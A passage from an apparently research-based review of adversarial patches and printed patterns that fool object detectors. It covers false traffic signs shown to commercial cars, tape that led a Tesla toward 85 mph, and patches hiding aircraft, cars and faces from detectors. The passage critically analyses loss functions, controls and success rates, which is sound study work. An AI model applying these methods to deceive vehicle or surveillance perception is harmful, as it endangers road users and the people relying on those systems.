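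The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 cm wide and tested them on two commercial systems from leading car brands. They mainly tried to make the cars report a 5 km/h speed limit, but also tested a children-crossing sign on one car. They put the posters either in front of the car or at the side of the road and drove past ten times in each set-up. After each run they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, as the Irvine study had recommended. A person in the back seat watched the car's displays, and a run counted as a success if the false sign appeared there. The overall success rate was 97%.

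The 97% is far above the 6.67% in the Irvine study, but the cars and signs were different, and the 97% is for appearing attacks only. It also comes from a few dozen drives at most. The researchers don't report driving past similar posters that hadn't been optimised, and a round poster with a red border might look enough like a speed limit sign to fool some cars anyway.

The digital tests did include something close to such a control. When Ma and colleagues removed the part of the loss that targets the detector, the success rate was 0.9% for stop signs and 0.3% for speed limit signs. With it, most versions of the method succeeded in 65% to 90% of images. This suggests that resembling a sign was not enough to fool the detector, and it may not have been enough to fool the cars either.

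DiffSign also transferred well to research detectors. On a sunny day, printed stop sign patterns made for YOLOv5 succeeded in 64% of frames on YOLOv4 and in 81% to 100% on five other detectors. Ma and colleagues write that the reasons are still poorly understood.

At night, the stop sign patterns' success rate on YOLOv5 fell to 47.8% of frames. The researchers argue that memory would raise this to 100% over a car's whole approach, since a single detection would be enough. But they did not test this on a car at night, and one of their two cars couldn't detect stop signs.

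### Misreading a sign and acting on it

These tests are evidence for two claims. The first is that a model relies on a weak cue, so a pattern can make it misread a sign that people read correctly. The second is that the whole car fails. This doesn't follow from the first, because it also depends on what the car does with the reading.

There is good evidence that detectors can report a stop sign from weak cues. Ma and colleagues left individual features out of the description of a stop sign and compared how detectors and people responded to the resulting pictures. Without the word "STOP", the detector still reported a stop sign in 82% of cases, but people recognised one in only 19%. With shape, colour, text and pattern all left out, the figures were 54% and 16%. These results show that the detector can report a stop sign without the word that people depend on most. They don't show how it responds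 to ordinary signs, because the pictures were optimised to fool it.

Recent work still often tests only this first claim. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) places a rotating infrared display in front of real signs and scores the attack by how two image classifiers label photographs taken from different distances. With the display in place but its lights off, both classifiers labelled a 30 km/h sign correctly at every distance, so the infrared light must have caused the errors. But a classifier's label can't show whether a car would have ignored the error or had already stored the correct sign.

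Ma and colleagues also tested how a misreading affects driving, using a simulated car that stops when it detects a stop sign. The pattern from *Seeing isn't Believing* did not make the car stop in any of ten runs. Outdoors, the same pattern worked on YOLOv3 only within about 15 m, and the researchers conclude that the simulated car detected the false sign too late to react. DiffSign worked from up to 30 m outdoors and made the simulated car stop in all ten runs. So even an appearing attack may fail if the car detects the false sign too late.

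A much simpler change to a sign did affect how a real car drove. The security company McAfee tested a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with Mobileye camera systems. Stickers designed against McAfee's own classifier made the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers then removed stickers one at a time and found that a single short strip of black tape on the 3 gave the same result. The cruise control, which could take its speed from the sign, began to accelerate the car towards 85 mph.

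If one strip of tape was enough to fool the Mobileye camera, the stickers may have worked because they made the 3 look more like an 8, not because an optimised pattern had transferred. TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding* reports Mobileye's reply that a person could have misread the altered sign too. The stickers' design had seemed to matter in tests on McAfee's own classifier, which read signs correctly when the stickers were in random places.

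McAfee found that the acceleration seemed possible only with the first version of the cruise control feature, and only after the driver double-tapped a lever to switch it on. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but in McAfee's account the driver braked well before the car reached 85 mph. Fortune (2020) reported that McAfee did not consider the problem a serious risk to motorists. McAfee also tested a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, and the altered sign didn't appear to fool it, though McAfee describes this testing as very limited.

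## Can patterns hide aircraft and vehicles from detectors looking down from above?

Drones and satellites take more pictures than people can check by hand, so analysts use detectors to search them for aircraft, ships and vehicles. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, point out that objects seen from above are often very small and close together. The camera also looks through more air than it would at street level, so fog, haze and changing light affect the image more. A parked aircraft can point in any direction, whereas a stop sign or a pedestrian is nearly always upright.

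The small size of the objects limits what a printed pattern can do. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, calculate how much detail the camera loses. If a square pattern has R coloured dots along each side, the side is s metres long and each image pixel covers g metres of ground, the number of dots across the width of one pixel is

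ρ = R · g / s

For a 2 m square with 256 dots along each side, and pixels that each cover 5.6 cm, ρ is about 7. Each pixel then averages about 50 dots, and the whole square is only 36 pixels wide, so only fairly coarse shapes can reach the detector.

### Patches on aircraft

Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, tested whether a patch could hide an aircraft from YOLOv2. They reasoned that a human analyst may see only the objects that the detector reports, and so may never see an aircraft it misses. They trained the patch with the loss that Thys and colleagues had used to hide people. Minimizing this loss lowers the highest objectness score in the image.

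The images came from DOTA, a dataset of about 2,800 satellite and aerial images with labels for 16 kinds of object. Adhikari and colleagues cut them into squares of 1024 by 1024 pixels. They optimised the patches on 2,200 squares that contained aircraft and tested them on another 850. They inserted all the patches digitally and did not print any.

Aircraft can point in any direction, so Adhikari and colleagues rotated the patch by any angle during optimisation, rather than by up to 20 degrees, the limit used for people. The finished patches consist mostly of circular patterns, which look much the same whichever way the aircraft points.

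The program made the large patch a fifth as wide and a fifth as high as the box around each aircraft, and the small patch a tenth as wide and a tenth as high. On an airliner 40 m long and 40 m wide, the small patch would measure 4 m by 4 m. The researchers counted YOLOv2's detections on the original images as correct, so AP without a patch is 100%. The noise control was a square of random colours.

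| Arrangement | Share of the box's area | AP with noise | AP with optimised patch | Points lost to noise | Further points lost to the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large patch on the aircraft | 4% | 52.3% | 5.6% | 47.7 | 46.7 |
| Small patch on the aircraft | 1% | 94.0% | 37.8% | 6.0 | 56.2 |
| Large patch beside the aircraft | 4% | 99.0% | 83.3% | 1.0 | 15.7 |

The large patch hid the most aircraft and lowered AP further than the small patch did, but noise of the same size accounts for half of its effect. About nine tenths of the small patch's effect comes from its pattern, so the small patch is better evidence that YOLOv2 responds to particular shapes and colours.

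Surprisingly, noise over 4% of the box nearly halved AP. An aircraft fills only part of its box, so the square hides a larger share of the aircraft than of the box. Random noise is also a conspicuous texture and may disturb the detector in ways that a plain cover would not. Testing a plain grey square would have shown how much of the loss came just from covering part of the aircraft.

In one example image of parked fighter jets with noise patches, YOLOv2 gave all but one jet a confidence of 0.45 to 0.78. With optimised patches, confidence was 0.14 for one jet and 0.01 to 0.04 for the rest, far below the detection threshold of 0.4.

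How well a pattern works also depends on the size at which the detector sees it. When Adhikari and colleagues shrank the large patch to the size of the small one, it lowered AP by 23.6 points more than noise did. The patch optimised at that size lowered it by 56.2 points. Splitting the small patch into two smaller ones with about the same total area did not make it more effective.

### Colour

Adhikari and colleagues also made a less colourful version of the small patch, which would be harder for people to notice. They added a measure of colourfulness to the loss:

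L_sal = √(σ_rg² + σ_yb²) + 0.3 · √(μ_rg² + μ_yb²), where rg = R − G and yb = (R + G)/2 − B

R, G and B are the red, green and blue values of each pixel, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the patch. Both rg and yb are zero for a grey pixel, so a patch made only of greys scores zero. The less colourful patch lowered AP much less than the original small patch did. Adhikari and colleagues take this as a sign that colour is important for fooling the detector.

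The extra term also gives the optimisation less freedom, and any such restriction would weaken a patch to some extent. Shrestha and colleagues later compared sets of colours more directly by limiting patches to palettes with different hues but the same number of colours, lightness and strength of colour. Success rates above the control ranged from 0.035 to 0.136, so the choice of hues affected how well a patch worked.

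A colourful patch may hide an aircraft from a detector but give away its position because the patch itself can be detected. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, made 24 patches to hide objects in drone images and found that the patches were on average 24% more detectable than the objects. He questions whether such patches count as camouflage.

### Printed patches on cars

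Adhikari and colleagues expected printed patches to work about as well as digital ones, but had not tested this. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the first such tests, with cars instead of aircraft. The team trained YOLOv3 on about 20,000 overhead images of cars and had full access to its weights. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 m up, and a car park from a drone at 60 m.

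One design was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 m on the car's roof. The other was three strips, each 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide, laid on the ground around three sides of the car. Because the strips change the surroundings and leave the car uncovered, their effect also gives some evidence of how much detectors rely on context.

The table shows how much each pattern lowered a car's objectness score in tests by Du and colleagues. For the digital tests, they averaged the reduction over all the cars in the test images. For the printed tests, they compared a car's average score in videos with and without the pattern.

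| Place and design | Digital, random pattern | Digital, optimised | Printed, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof | 29% | 71% | 66% to 80% |
| Side street, strips | 22% | 81% | 57% (grey car), 25% (white car) |
| Car park, roof | 51% | 88% | 79% (blue car), 49% (grey car), 25% (white car) |

In the side street, the printed roof patches worked about as well as the digital ones. The strips worked better than the roof patches on the computer but worse outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest this is because a roof patch moves with the car and stays visible, while small errors in placing the strips change their position relative to the car.

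When the white car stood in the sun with a patch on its roof, the detector's score for it fell by 71% in the side street but by only 25% under similar conditions in the car park. Du and colleagues had placed the camera higher in the car park and optimised a different patch for it, so either change could explain the difference. Cost and the need for flight approval kept them from testing every combination of car, light and movement.

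A patch hides a car only if it lowers the detector's score below the threshold for reporting, which is usually 0.5. A car that scores 0.9 without a patch would score about 0.26 after a 71% reduction, so the detector would miss it. After a 25% reduction it would score about 0.67, and the detector would still report it.

Du and colleagues did not film cars with a printed random pattern. This matters most in the car park, where a random pattern lowered scores by 51% in the digital test. The printed patches on the grey and white cars lowered scores no more than that, so these two results are weak evidence that the patches' specific design had an effect. In the side street, every printed roof patch lowered scores more than twice as much as the random pattern did in the digital test.

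### Pattern, covering and weather

Woo and Lee repeated the digital tests in the side street with their own patches. Their table credits the results for printed patches to Du and colleagues, and all eleven values are the same, so these results are not a second field test. The new digital results help show how much any pattern on the roof impairs a car detector.

Without a patch, the detector's mAP was 56.2%. A roof patch of random noise lowered it to 20.0% and the optimised patch to 6.0%. Random noise therefore accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost, although Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised pattern. The objectness scores support their view better, falling by 29% on average with the random patch and by 73% with the optimised one. A modest fall in score can greatly reduce mAP if the cars then score lower than false boxes elsewhere in the image.

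The noise may have had such a large effect because the detector had not been trained on images of that street. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared a general detector of cars seen from above with a copy trained further on images from the test site. The table gives the average confidence for cars in drone images of a car park, with patches added digitally.

| Pattern on the roof | General detector | Detector trained on the site |
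|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Optimised against the general detector | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Optimised against the site's detector | – | 0.43 |

Extra training made the detector almost immune to random patterns but not to optimised ones, which lowered its confidence by 0.38 to 0.50 points more than the random pattern did. Both kinds of patch cover the roof equally, so covering the roof can't explain the difference.

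Wang and colleagues also report results for printed roof patches in the side street that Du and colleagues had used. Confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.01 for the general detector and from 0.96 to 0.38 for the one trained on the site. For the second detector, the standard deviation was 0.37, so the patch's effect varied greatly from case to case. Like the earlier test, this one did not include a printed noise patch as a control.

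Du and colleagues also added artificial snow, rain and fog to the images during optimisation to prepare their patches for weather, and Woo and Lee later did the same. Du and colleagues found that this made the patches weaker, even on test images with the same artificial weather. Woo and Lee reached the same conclusion from objectness scores, but their patches prepared for weather lowered mAP more than the others in all six comparisons, which suggests the opposite. The effect therefore remains unclear, and neither group tested it with printed patches.

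Smoothness had a clearer effect. Woo and Lee's strips lowered scores by only 33% when made without a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. The reduction was about 80% with a moderate penalty and 47% with a very strong one. These tests were digital, so no printer or camera blurred the pattern, but the program shrank each image to 256 by 256 pixels before detection, which probably removed fine detail much as distance does.

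### A full-size car

In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) covered a whole Peugeot 307 in matt film printed with a texture made to fool YOLOv3. Researchers had mostly tested such textures in simulation or on toy-sized models, because wrapping a real car is expensive.

They took 394 photographs of the car with and without the film. Most of the camera positions were at ground level, and the highest was a roof about two storeys up, so the photographs mainly test whether the texture still works when moved from simulation to a real car, and only partly whether it works from overhead. The table gives the share of cars that each detector missed, first without the texture and then with it. RT-DETR is a transformer-based detector.

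| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% → 59.5% | 31.6% → 19.8% | 3.9% → 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% → 63.2% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 4.7% → 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% → 63.3% | 32.8% → 62.8% | 0% → 2.5% |

The texture raised YOLOv5's miss rate by 31 points in simulation but by 13 on the real car. The effect shrank more for the other two detectors, and for RT-DETR it fell from 50 points to 2.5. Two older detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, missed the real car slightly less often with the texture than without it.

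The test on a real car differed from the one on a computer in several ways. The texture had been designed for a different car, so Di and colleagues had to stretch and crop it to fit the Peugeot. They also enlarged a pattern made for a model 24 times smaller, using software that fills in missing detail. The film left the windows, wheels and headlights uncovered and didn't change the car's outline. In photographs taken at dusk, YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car only 7.6% of the time. Di and colleagues think the camera recorded less of the texture in low light, while the car's outline and wheels were still recognisable.

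The simulation may also have exaggerated the attack's effect. YOLOv5 missed 29% of the simulated cars without any texture, against 4% of the real ones, so the simulated cars were already harder to detect without the attack. The researchers photographed the plain and wrapped cars about a week apart, which makes differences of a few percentage points unreliable. They also didn't test an ordinary multicoloured wrap, so some of the increase in YOLOv5's misses might come from the car's unusual appearance.

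The pattern seemed to work better from directly above than on the ground, where its results were weak. Di and colleagues took 26 drone photographs of the wrapped car, in which one detector or another labelled it a snowboard, a bottle or a mobile phone. They argue that the car is easier to disguise from above because the camera sees mostly the patterned roof and few of the parts that identify a car. But they give no success rates, and no drone results for the plain car. The detectors were trained on COCO, whose photographs are mostly taken from the ground, so they might have mislabelled any car seen from that angle.

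### Printed decals without a clear effect

Shrestha and colleagues reported weaker results for the attack in September 2026. They optimised flat decals for vehicle roofs and tested them on detectors and on segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. For each model, they subtracted the success rate of a control decal of the same size from that of the optimised decal. The difference was no more than 2.6% for any detector, even in simulation. Most of the apparent success against detectors came from putting any object of that size on the vehicle.

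Shrestha and colleagues also tested whether a printer's limited colours weaken a pattern. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to see which ones their printer could reproduce, then restricted the optimisation to those. The resulting decal was weaker against two of the four detectors than one made with an evenly spaced set of digital colours, but stronger against three of six segmentation models. Limited printer colours therefore don't generally explain why patterns work less well in the field than on screen.

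The researchers photographed printed decals and found no sign that the attack still worked. They put the upper limit of its success rate at 13.3%, above the 12.1% that the simulation had predicted, so the test could not rule out that the decals worked as well as expected. Shrestha and colleagues cite a study by Hartnett and colleagues, who printed patches for overhead detectors and also concluded that the real threat may be smaller than earlier work had suggested.

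These results don't refute those of Du and colleagues, who optimised their patches for the same detector and places they tested. Shrestha and colleagues had access to the weights of only two of their models, and relied on their attacks transferring to the rest. Their decals were already weak in simulation, so printing couldn't weaken them much further.

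## What do the patterns show about the features detectors use?

When a printed pattern lowers a detector's score, it shows that the detector is sensitive to that pattern. The detector may still rely on something quite different to find people in ordinary photographs. Suppose, as an invented example, that its score for "person" is

s = 4a − 10b

Here a measures how clearly a head and shoulders are visible, and b measures how much of a particular arrangement of coloured shapes the image contains, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In ordinary photographs b is nearly always zero, so the detector relies on the head and shoulders alone. Hiding them completely lowers the score by 4, but printing the arrangement on someone's chest lowers it by 10, so an optimised patch would contain the arrangement. Someone who studied only the finished patch would learn that the detector responds to the arrangement,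 but not that it normally relies on the head and shoulders.

To measure how much a detector relies on a cue, researchers have to remove the cue from ordinary images and see how far accuracy falls. Most patch experiments add a pattern instead, so they measure only sensitivity. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction for classifiers in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that a model may favour one cue in an artificial test because it stands out, but still depend on another in natural images.

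### Patches that came to look like faces

In *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019) optimised patches to hide faces from a face detector. The patches came to look like faces, although the loss function had no term for resembling a face.

The researchers trained the detector on WIDER FACE, a collection of 32,203 images with 393,703 labelled faces. They then optimised a single patch P to work on every face. It covered a quarter of the box around each face, usually over the forehead. The optimisation maximised

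L(P) = −(1/N) Σ over i of log(Sᵢ)

where Sᵢ is the face score of candidate box i. The sum covers only the N candidates that have an IoU of more than 0.6 with a real face, and it grows as their scores fall.

Yang and colleagues started their patches from eleven images: seven ordinary pictures from ImageNet, three photographs of faces and one of random noise. All eleven ended up looking like faces. The same thing happened when they changed the patch's size or position, used larger networks, or attacked three other detector designs.

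The table shows recall on the easiest part of the test set, with a confidence threshold of 0.99. Without a patch, recall was 73.4%.

| Starting image | Recall before optimisation | Recall after optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Parachute | 51.8% | 0.5% |
| Lemon | 53.4% | 0.1% |
| Bottle | 53.5% | 1.1% |
| Banana | 55.2% | 5.0% |
| Three photographs of faces | 30.2% to 39.5% | 0% to 0.1% |

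A noise patch lowered recall by 18.5 points, and optimising the patch lowered it by a further 52.2 points. The threshold is so strict that the detector missed a quarter of these easy faces even without a patch. A face with a score of 0.98 counts as hidden, so some of the hidden faces may have lost very little confidence.

In Yang and colleagues' results, pasting in any of three photographs of a face lowered recall by 15 to 25 points more than noise of the same size did, although they write that the photographs caused no significant drop. A small face in that position therefore interferes with detecting the larger one, but much less than an optimised patch does. The detector didn't have to report the small face for this to happen. With one of the photographs, recall was only 38.3% even though precision stayed at 98.4%, which means there were few false boxes.

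The detector's training may explain the interference. During training, a box counted as background if its IoU with every labelled face was below 0.4. A small face that covers a quarter of a large box has an IoU of about 0.25 with it, so the detector learned to give low scores to large boxes that contain only a small face. A face-like patch may make the box around a real face resemble one of these.

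### How the loss produced the faces

Yang and colleagues attribute the patches' resemblance to faces to the loss, which lowered the scores of boxes that fitted the real face but did not limit the scores of boxes on the patch. The detector reported the patches as faces, and precision fell from 99.0% to 2.7% for the patch that started from noise.

The researchers then changed the loss to include every box with a score above 0.5, wherever it was, so a patch that the detector took for a face now counted against the attack. The new patches didn't look like faces, and the detector no longer reported them. In the most effective version, the loss included high-scoring boxes near either the real face or the patch. Recall was 20.6%, 34 points lower than with noise, and precision was 98.2%.

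Looking like a face was therefore only one solution to a particular loss, and a patch can hide a face without looking like one. Still, the optimisation behind the original patches started from an image of a lemon, followed only the detector's gradient, and produced a picture that people recognise as a face. The detector must have learned some facial cues that people also use, just as YOLOv2 had learned cues for a teddy bear. The patches can't show how much the detector depends on each of these cues to detect an ordinary face.

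The face-like patches lowered recall further, which may mean that facial cues disturb this detector especially well. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the second loss also had to keep the detector from reporting the patch. Both kinds of patch needed to be large and mostly complete to work. When Yang and colleagues removed half of a face-like patch, recall rose from 2.7% to between 31% and 47%, depending on the half. When they shrank the best of the other patches to 60% of its size, recall was 62.5%.

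Patches made to fool person detectors can also resemble other objects. In *DOEPatch*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) found that YOLOv2 detected one of their patches as a teddy bear, YOLOv3 detected another as an apple, and Faster R-CNN detected a third as a potted plant. The number of candidate boxes for "person" fell sharply, while the number for some other classes rose.

Tan and colleagues also made heat maps with Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. Adding a patch changed the map over 61% to 68% of the area of each person's box. But they made the maps with a separate ImageNet classifier instead of the detectors under attack, and they report no maps for a noise patch. The maps are therefore weak evidence of which features the detectors had been using.

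### Patches that do not touch the object

Unlike a patch on the chest, a patch elsewhere in the image doesn't cover any part of the person. If it still makes the detector miss the person, the detector's output for that person must depend on what is around them.

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found a serious flaw in DPatch, the 2018 corner patch that seemed to have shown this already. Its optimisation could push pixel values outside the range an image can have, producing some colours that could not exist. When they restricted DPatch to valid colours, it lowered YOLOv3's mAP on COCO from 55.4% to 39.6%, which they describe as only slightly better than a random image.

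They trained their own patch to maximise the loss that YOLOv3 had been trained to minimise, averaged over many images, positions and angles. The patch was 80 to 120 pixels across in images of 416 by 416 pixels and could appear anywhere. It lowered mAP to 13.8%, and with a confidence threshold of 0.5 it lowered mAP from 40.9% to 7.2%. When they printed the patch and held it in front of a webcam, YOLOv3 missed other objects in the scene, though the effect was weaker on objects further from the patch.

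The finished patch had zebra-like stripes and drew most of the detector's candidate boxes to itself. This makes the mAP figures harder to interpret, because mAP falls both when the detector misses real objects and when it reports false ones. At the lowest threshold, "zebra" had the lowest AP of all 80 classes, at 1.3%, which could well be because the detector reported false zebras on the patch.

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, separated the two effects using YOLOv2 and PASCAL VOC images. They put a patch in the top left corner of each image, where it covered less than 6% of the area, and used only images in which no object of the target class touched the patch. The optimisation lowered the class score of the real objects, and the researchers ignored any false boxes on the patch when they calculated mAP.

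Without a patch, mAP was 76.0%. It was 76.3% with a white square in the corner and 76.2% with random noise, but 55.4% with an optimised patch. The optimised patches were made separately for each image. A single patch for each class worked just as well on average when tested on new images, lowering mAP from 76.9% to 56.2%. The effect varied greatly between classes. AP fell from 79.3% to 29.7% for aeroplanes and from 87.6% to 42.1% for trains, but it hardly changed for dining tables.

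### Does this mean that detectors rely on context?

YOLOv2's output for each location depends on pixels from almost the whole image. Saha and colleagues built a version in which the later layers could not combine information from neighbouring positions. The corner patch did not lower this version's mAP, which was 59.55% before the attack and 59.57% after. The attack therefore works by spreading the patch's influence across the image through the network's layers.

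This version was also 17 points less accurate on clean images. The change also made the network less powerful and worse at detecting large objects, so the drop is not a reliable measure of how much YOLOv2 relies on context.

A second version gives better evidence. Saha and colleagues kept the original architecture but added a penalty during training. For each detected object, they calculated how strongly each position in one of the network's layers influenced the object's score, and scaled these influences to add up to 1. The added loss was

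L = −Σ over positions i, j inside the box of β̂ᵢⱼ

where β̂ᵢⱼ is the influence of position i, j. Minimising this loss moves the influence from the surroundings into the object's box.

| Version of YOLOv2 | mAP, clean | mAP, corner patch | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9% | 56.2% | 20.6 |
| Without wide filters in later layers | 59.6% | 59.6% | 0 |
| With the penalty on outside influence | 76.1% | 64.8% | 11.3 |

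The penalty removed almost half of the attack's effect and reduced accuracy on clean images by less than one point. The original detector therefore didn't need much of its sensitivity to the corner to find objects in ordinary photographs.

Context may still matter on ordinary images. The original detector may have used the surroundings, and the retrained one may have learned to use cues on the object instead. Cropping away the background comes closer to testing whether a detector relies on context. When Lu and colleagues did this with unaltered stop signs, YOLO found far fewer of them. Aeroplanes and trains may have lost the most in the corner-patch test because they usually appear against sky or beside track, but Saha and colleagues did not test this.

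### Texture and shape

Patches and adversarial clothes usually leave a person's outline visible, so when they fool a detector, one might conclude that it relies on texture more than shape. An experiment on classifiers that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2018 had already made this idea popular.

They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, and recorded which of the two labels the classifier gave. The measure was

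shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of images labelled by shape and n_t is the number labelled by texture. People mostly chose the shape, but networks trained on ImageNet mostly chose the texture.

Burgert and colleagues argue that the test's design favoured this result. The borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, and it often included pieces of outline. Participants answered by clicking on icons showing each object's silhouette, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

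The test also measured preference between cues rather than reliance on each one, so Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time. They reduced texture by smoothing the image while keeping its edges. They disrupted shape by cutting the image into squares and shuffling them. A coarse grid broke up the overall outline, and a finer grid broke up the object's parts. ResNet50, a standard classifier, kept 80% of its original accuracy with reduced texture and 83% with the coarse grid, but only 28% with the finer grid. People kept 76% with the finer grid. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel.

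However, the changes were not equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture in the image, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. So the gap between 80% and 28% exaggerates how much more the network depends on local shape than on texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues also criticise Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for fine texture, in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026).

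Kim and colleagues identify another problem with the shape bias score. A model that labels 8% of images by shape and 2% by texture scores 0.8, and so does one that labels 80% by shape and 20% by texture, although the second uses both cues far more. The 2018 images were also hard to recognise. When networks could choose any ImageNet label instead of one of 16, they gave the shape's label for only 4% of images and the texture's label for 21%. On a new set of images that each showed only one cue clearly, the same networks recognised 46% by shape and 63% by texture. These rates show that the networks have learned both cues, but not how much they use each on typical photographs, because the researchers chose objects that people find easy to recognise by one cue or the other.

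Training can change a network's preference for texture over shape without changing its architecture. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that an ordinary ResNet50 prefers texture, with a shape bias of 0.34. The same architecture scored 0.90 when its training was modelled on how human vision develops. *The Shape of Events* (2026) also reports a network whose choices moved towards shape, but describes this as a change of preference, because such a test can't by itself show that the network relies on shape.

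All of these experiments used classifiers. Detectors often start from a classifier's features, so the results are relevant, but they don't show directly which features a person detector uses. Those features may also depend on the training images. Burgert and colleagues found that classifiers of satellite and aerial images depended more on texture than classifiers of everyday photographs did. If aircraft detectors depend on texture in a similar way, that might help patterns work against them. Colour also seemed to matter in patterns against aircraft detectors.

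### The same colours upside down

In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) tested whether a patch's general appearance is enough to fool a person detector. They thought their best patch for YOLOv2, which had shapes resembling people and umbrellas, looked rather like a Georges Seurat painting of a crowded park. They pasted a piece of the painting onto people in COCO images, in the same way as the patch.

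YOLOv2's AP for people was 63.6% without a patch. A plain grey rectangle lowered it to 48.0%, the piece of the painting to 43.4% and the optimised patch to 10.7%. On some other detectors, the painting lowered AP no more than the grey rectangle did. A picture can therefore look like a patch to people, in its colours and rough shapes, but lack most of the patch's effect.

Wu and colleagues also printed the patch and photographed people holding it upright and upside down. The upside-down patch had the same colours and fine detail, but it performed poorly. They take this as evidence that the patch exploits something specific that the detector has learned, because otherwise any similar texture would have worked.

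This result also counts against a simple texture-based explanation, since grass or fur has much the same texture either way up. The detector seems to respond to how the shapes in the patch are arranged. Two possible contributors to the result are that the detector learned from photographs in which people and most objects are upright, and that the optimisation did not include upside-down patches.

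### What hundreds of patches have in common

If every optimisation produced a completely different pattern, each patch might exploit its own accident in the network. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Eigenpatches*, looked for common structure in 375 patches that they had optimised to hide people from YOLOv7. They used principal component analysis, which finds a small set of basic images that can be mixed to approximate every image in a collection. With k basic images, or components, the approximation of patch i is

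P̂ᵢ = Σ from j = 1 to k of λᵢⱼ Eⱼ

where Eⱼ is a component and λᵢⱼ is its weight in that patch. The researchers rebuilt every patch from different numbers of components and tested the results on the INRIA images.

| Patch | mAP | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | – |
| Plain grey | 0.74 | 0% |
| Original patches | 0.46 | 100% |
| Rebuilt from 2 components | 0.63 | 37% |
| Rebuilt from 8 components | 0.58 | 56% |
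| Rebuilt from 64 components | 0.57 | 59% |
| Rebuilt from 256 components | 0.51 | 81% |

Eight components reproduced more than half of the effect, and the next 56 added almost nothing. A large part of the patches' effect therefore comes from a few broad arrangements of colour that they share. The rest comes from detail that varies between patches and needs hundreds of components to reproduce.

The grey squares are a strong control because they were so large. Each side was three quarters as long as the longer side of the person's box, so a square on a standing person would cover the full width of the body and most of its height. YOLOv7 still found people as well as before, presumably from their heads and feet. The optimised patches left the same parts visible but cut mAP by more than a third.

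The shared components don't necessarily correspond to features that YOLOv7 uses. All 375 patches came from the same detector and photographs and nearly the same procedure, including a penalty on fine detail, so a different procedure might have produced different components. A few components can summarise any collection of smooth images fairly well, because neighbouring pixels have similar colours. That can explain why the rebuilt patches look like the originals, but not why they still hide people, since smooth grey squares didn't hide them.

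### Patches on detectors they were not made for

A pattern that works only on one detector may exploit an accident of that detector's weights. One that transfers to many detectors more probably exploits something they have all learned. Wu and colleagues carried out the first systematic test of this for person detectors. Their loss was

L(P) = average over images and transformations of Σ over i of max(Sᵢ + 1, 0)²

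where Sᵢ is the detector's raw score for candidate box i, and a positive score means that a person is present. The loss penalises every box with a score above −1, unlike the 2019 cardboard patch, whose loss included only the highest-scoring box. Wu and colleagues optimised the patches on 10,000 COCO photographs. They also retrained some of the detectors from scratch, to see whether a patch would still work on new weights. The table gives AP for people.

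| Pattern | YOLOv2 | YOLOv2, retrained | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 62.7% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| Random noise | 52.0% | 52.5% | 70.0% | 59.8% |
| Plain grey | 48.0% | 47.1% | 65.6% | 50.0% |
| Patch for YOLOv2 | 10.7% | 7.5% | 18.1% | 21.5% |
| Patch for YOLOv3 | 20.0% | 15.9% | 17.8% | 31.5% |
| Patch for Faster R-CNN | 22.6% | 12.9% | 40.2% | 23.5% |

Every optimised patch lowered AP much more than a plain grey one on every detector in the table. The patch for YOLOv2 worked even better on the retrained copy than on the original, so it didn't depend on one set of weights. It also lowered Faster R-CNN's AP slightly more than the patch made for Faster R-CNN. Plain grey lowered AP more than random noise on all of these detectors, so a noise control alone can understate the effect of covering part of a person.

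Wu and colleagues put the patch for people on all 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC, and it lowered AP more than a grey patch did for every kind. For horses, AP was 8.3% with this patch and 27.9% with a patch made for horses. They suggest that this may be because people appear in photographs with most other kinds of object. The pattern may also make the detector less likely to report objects of any kind, in which case it would be poor evidence about the features used to detect people.

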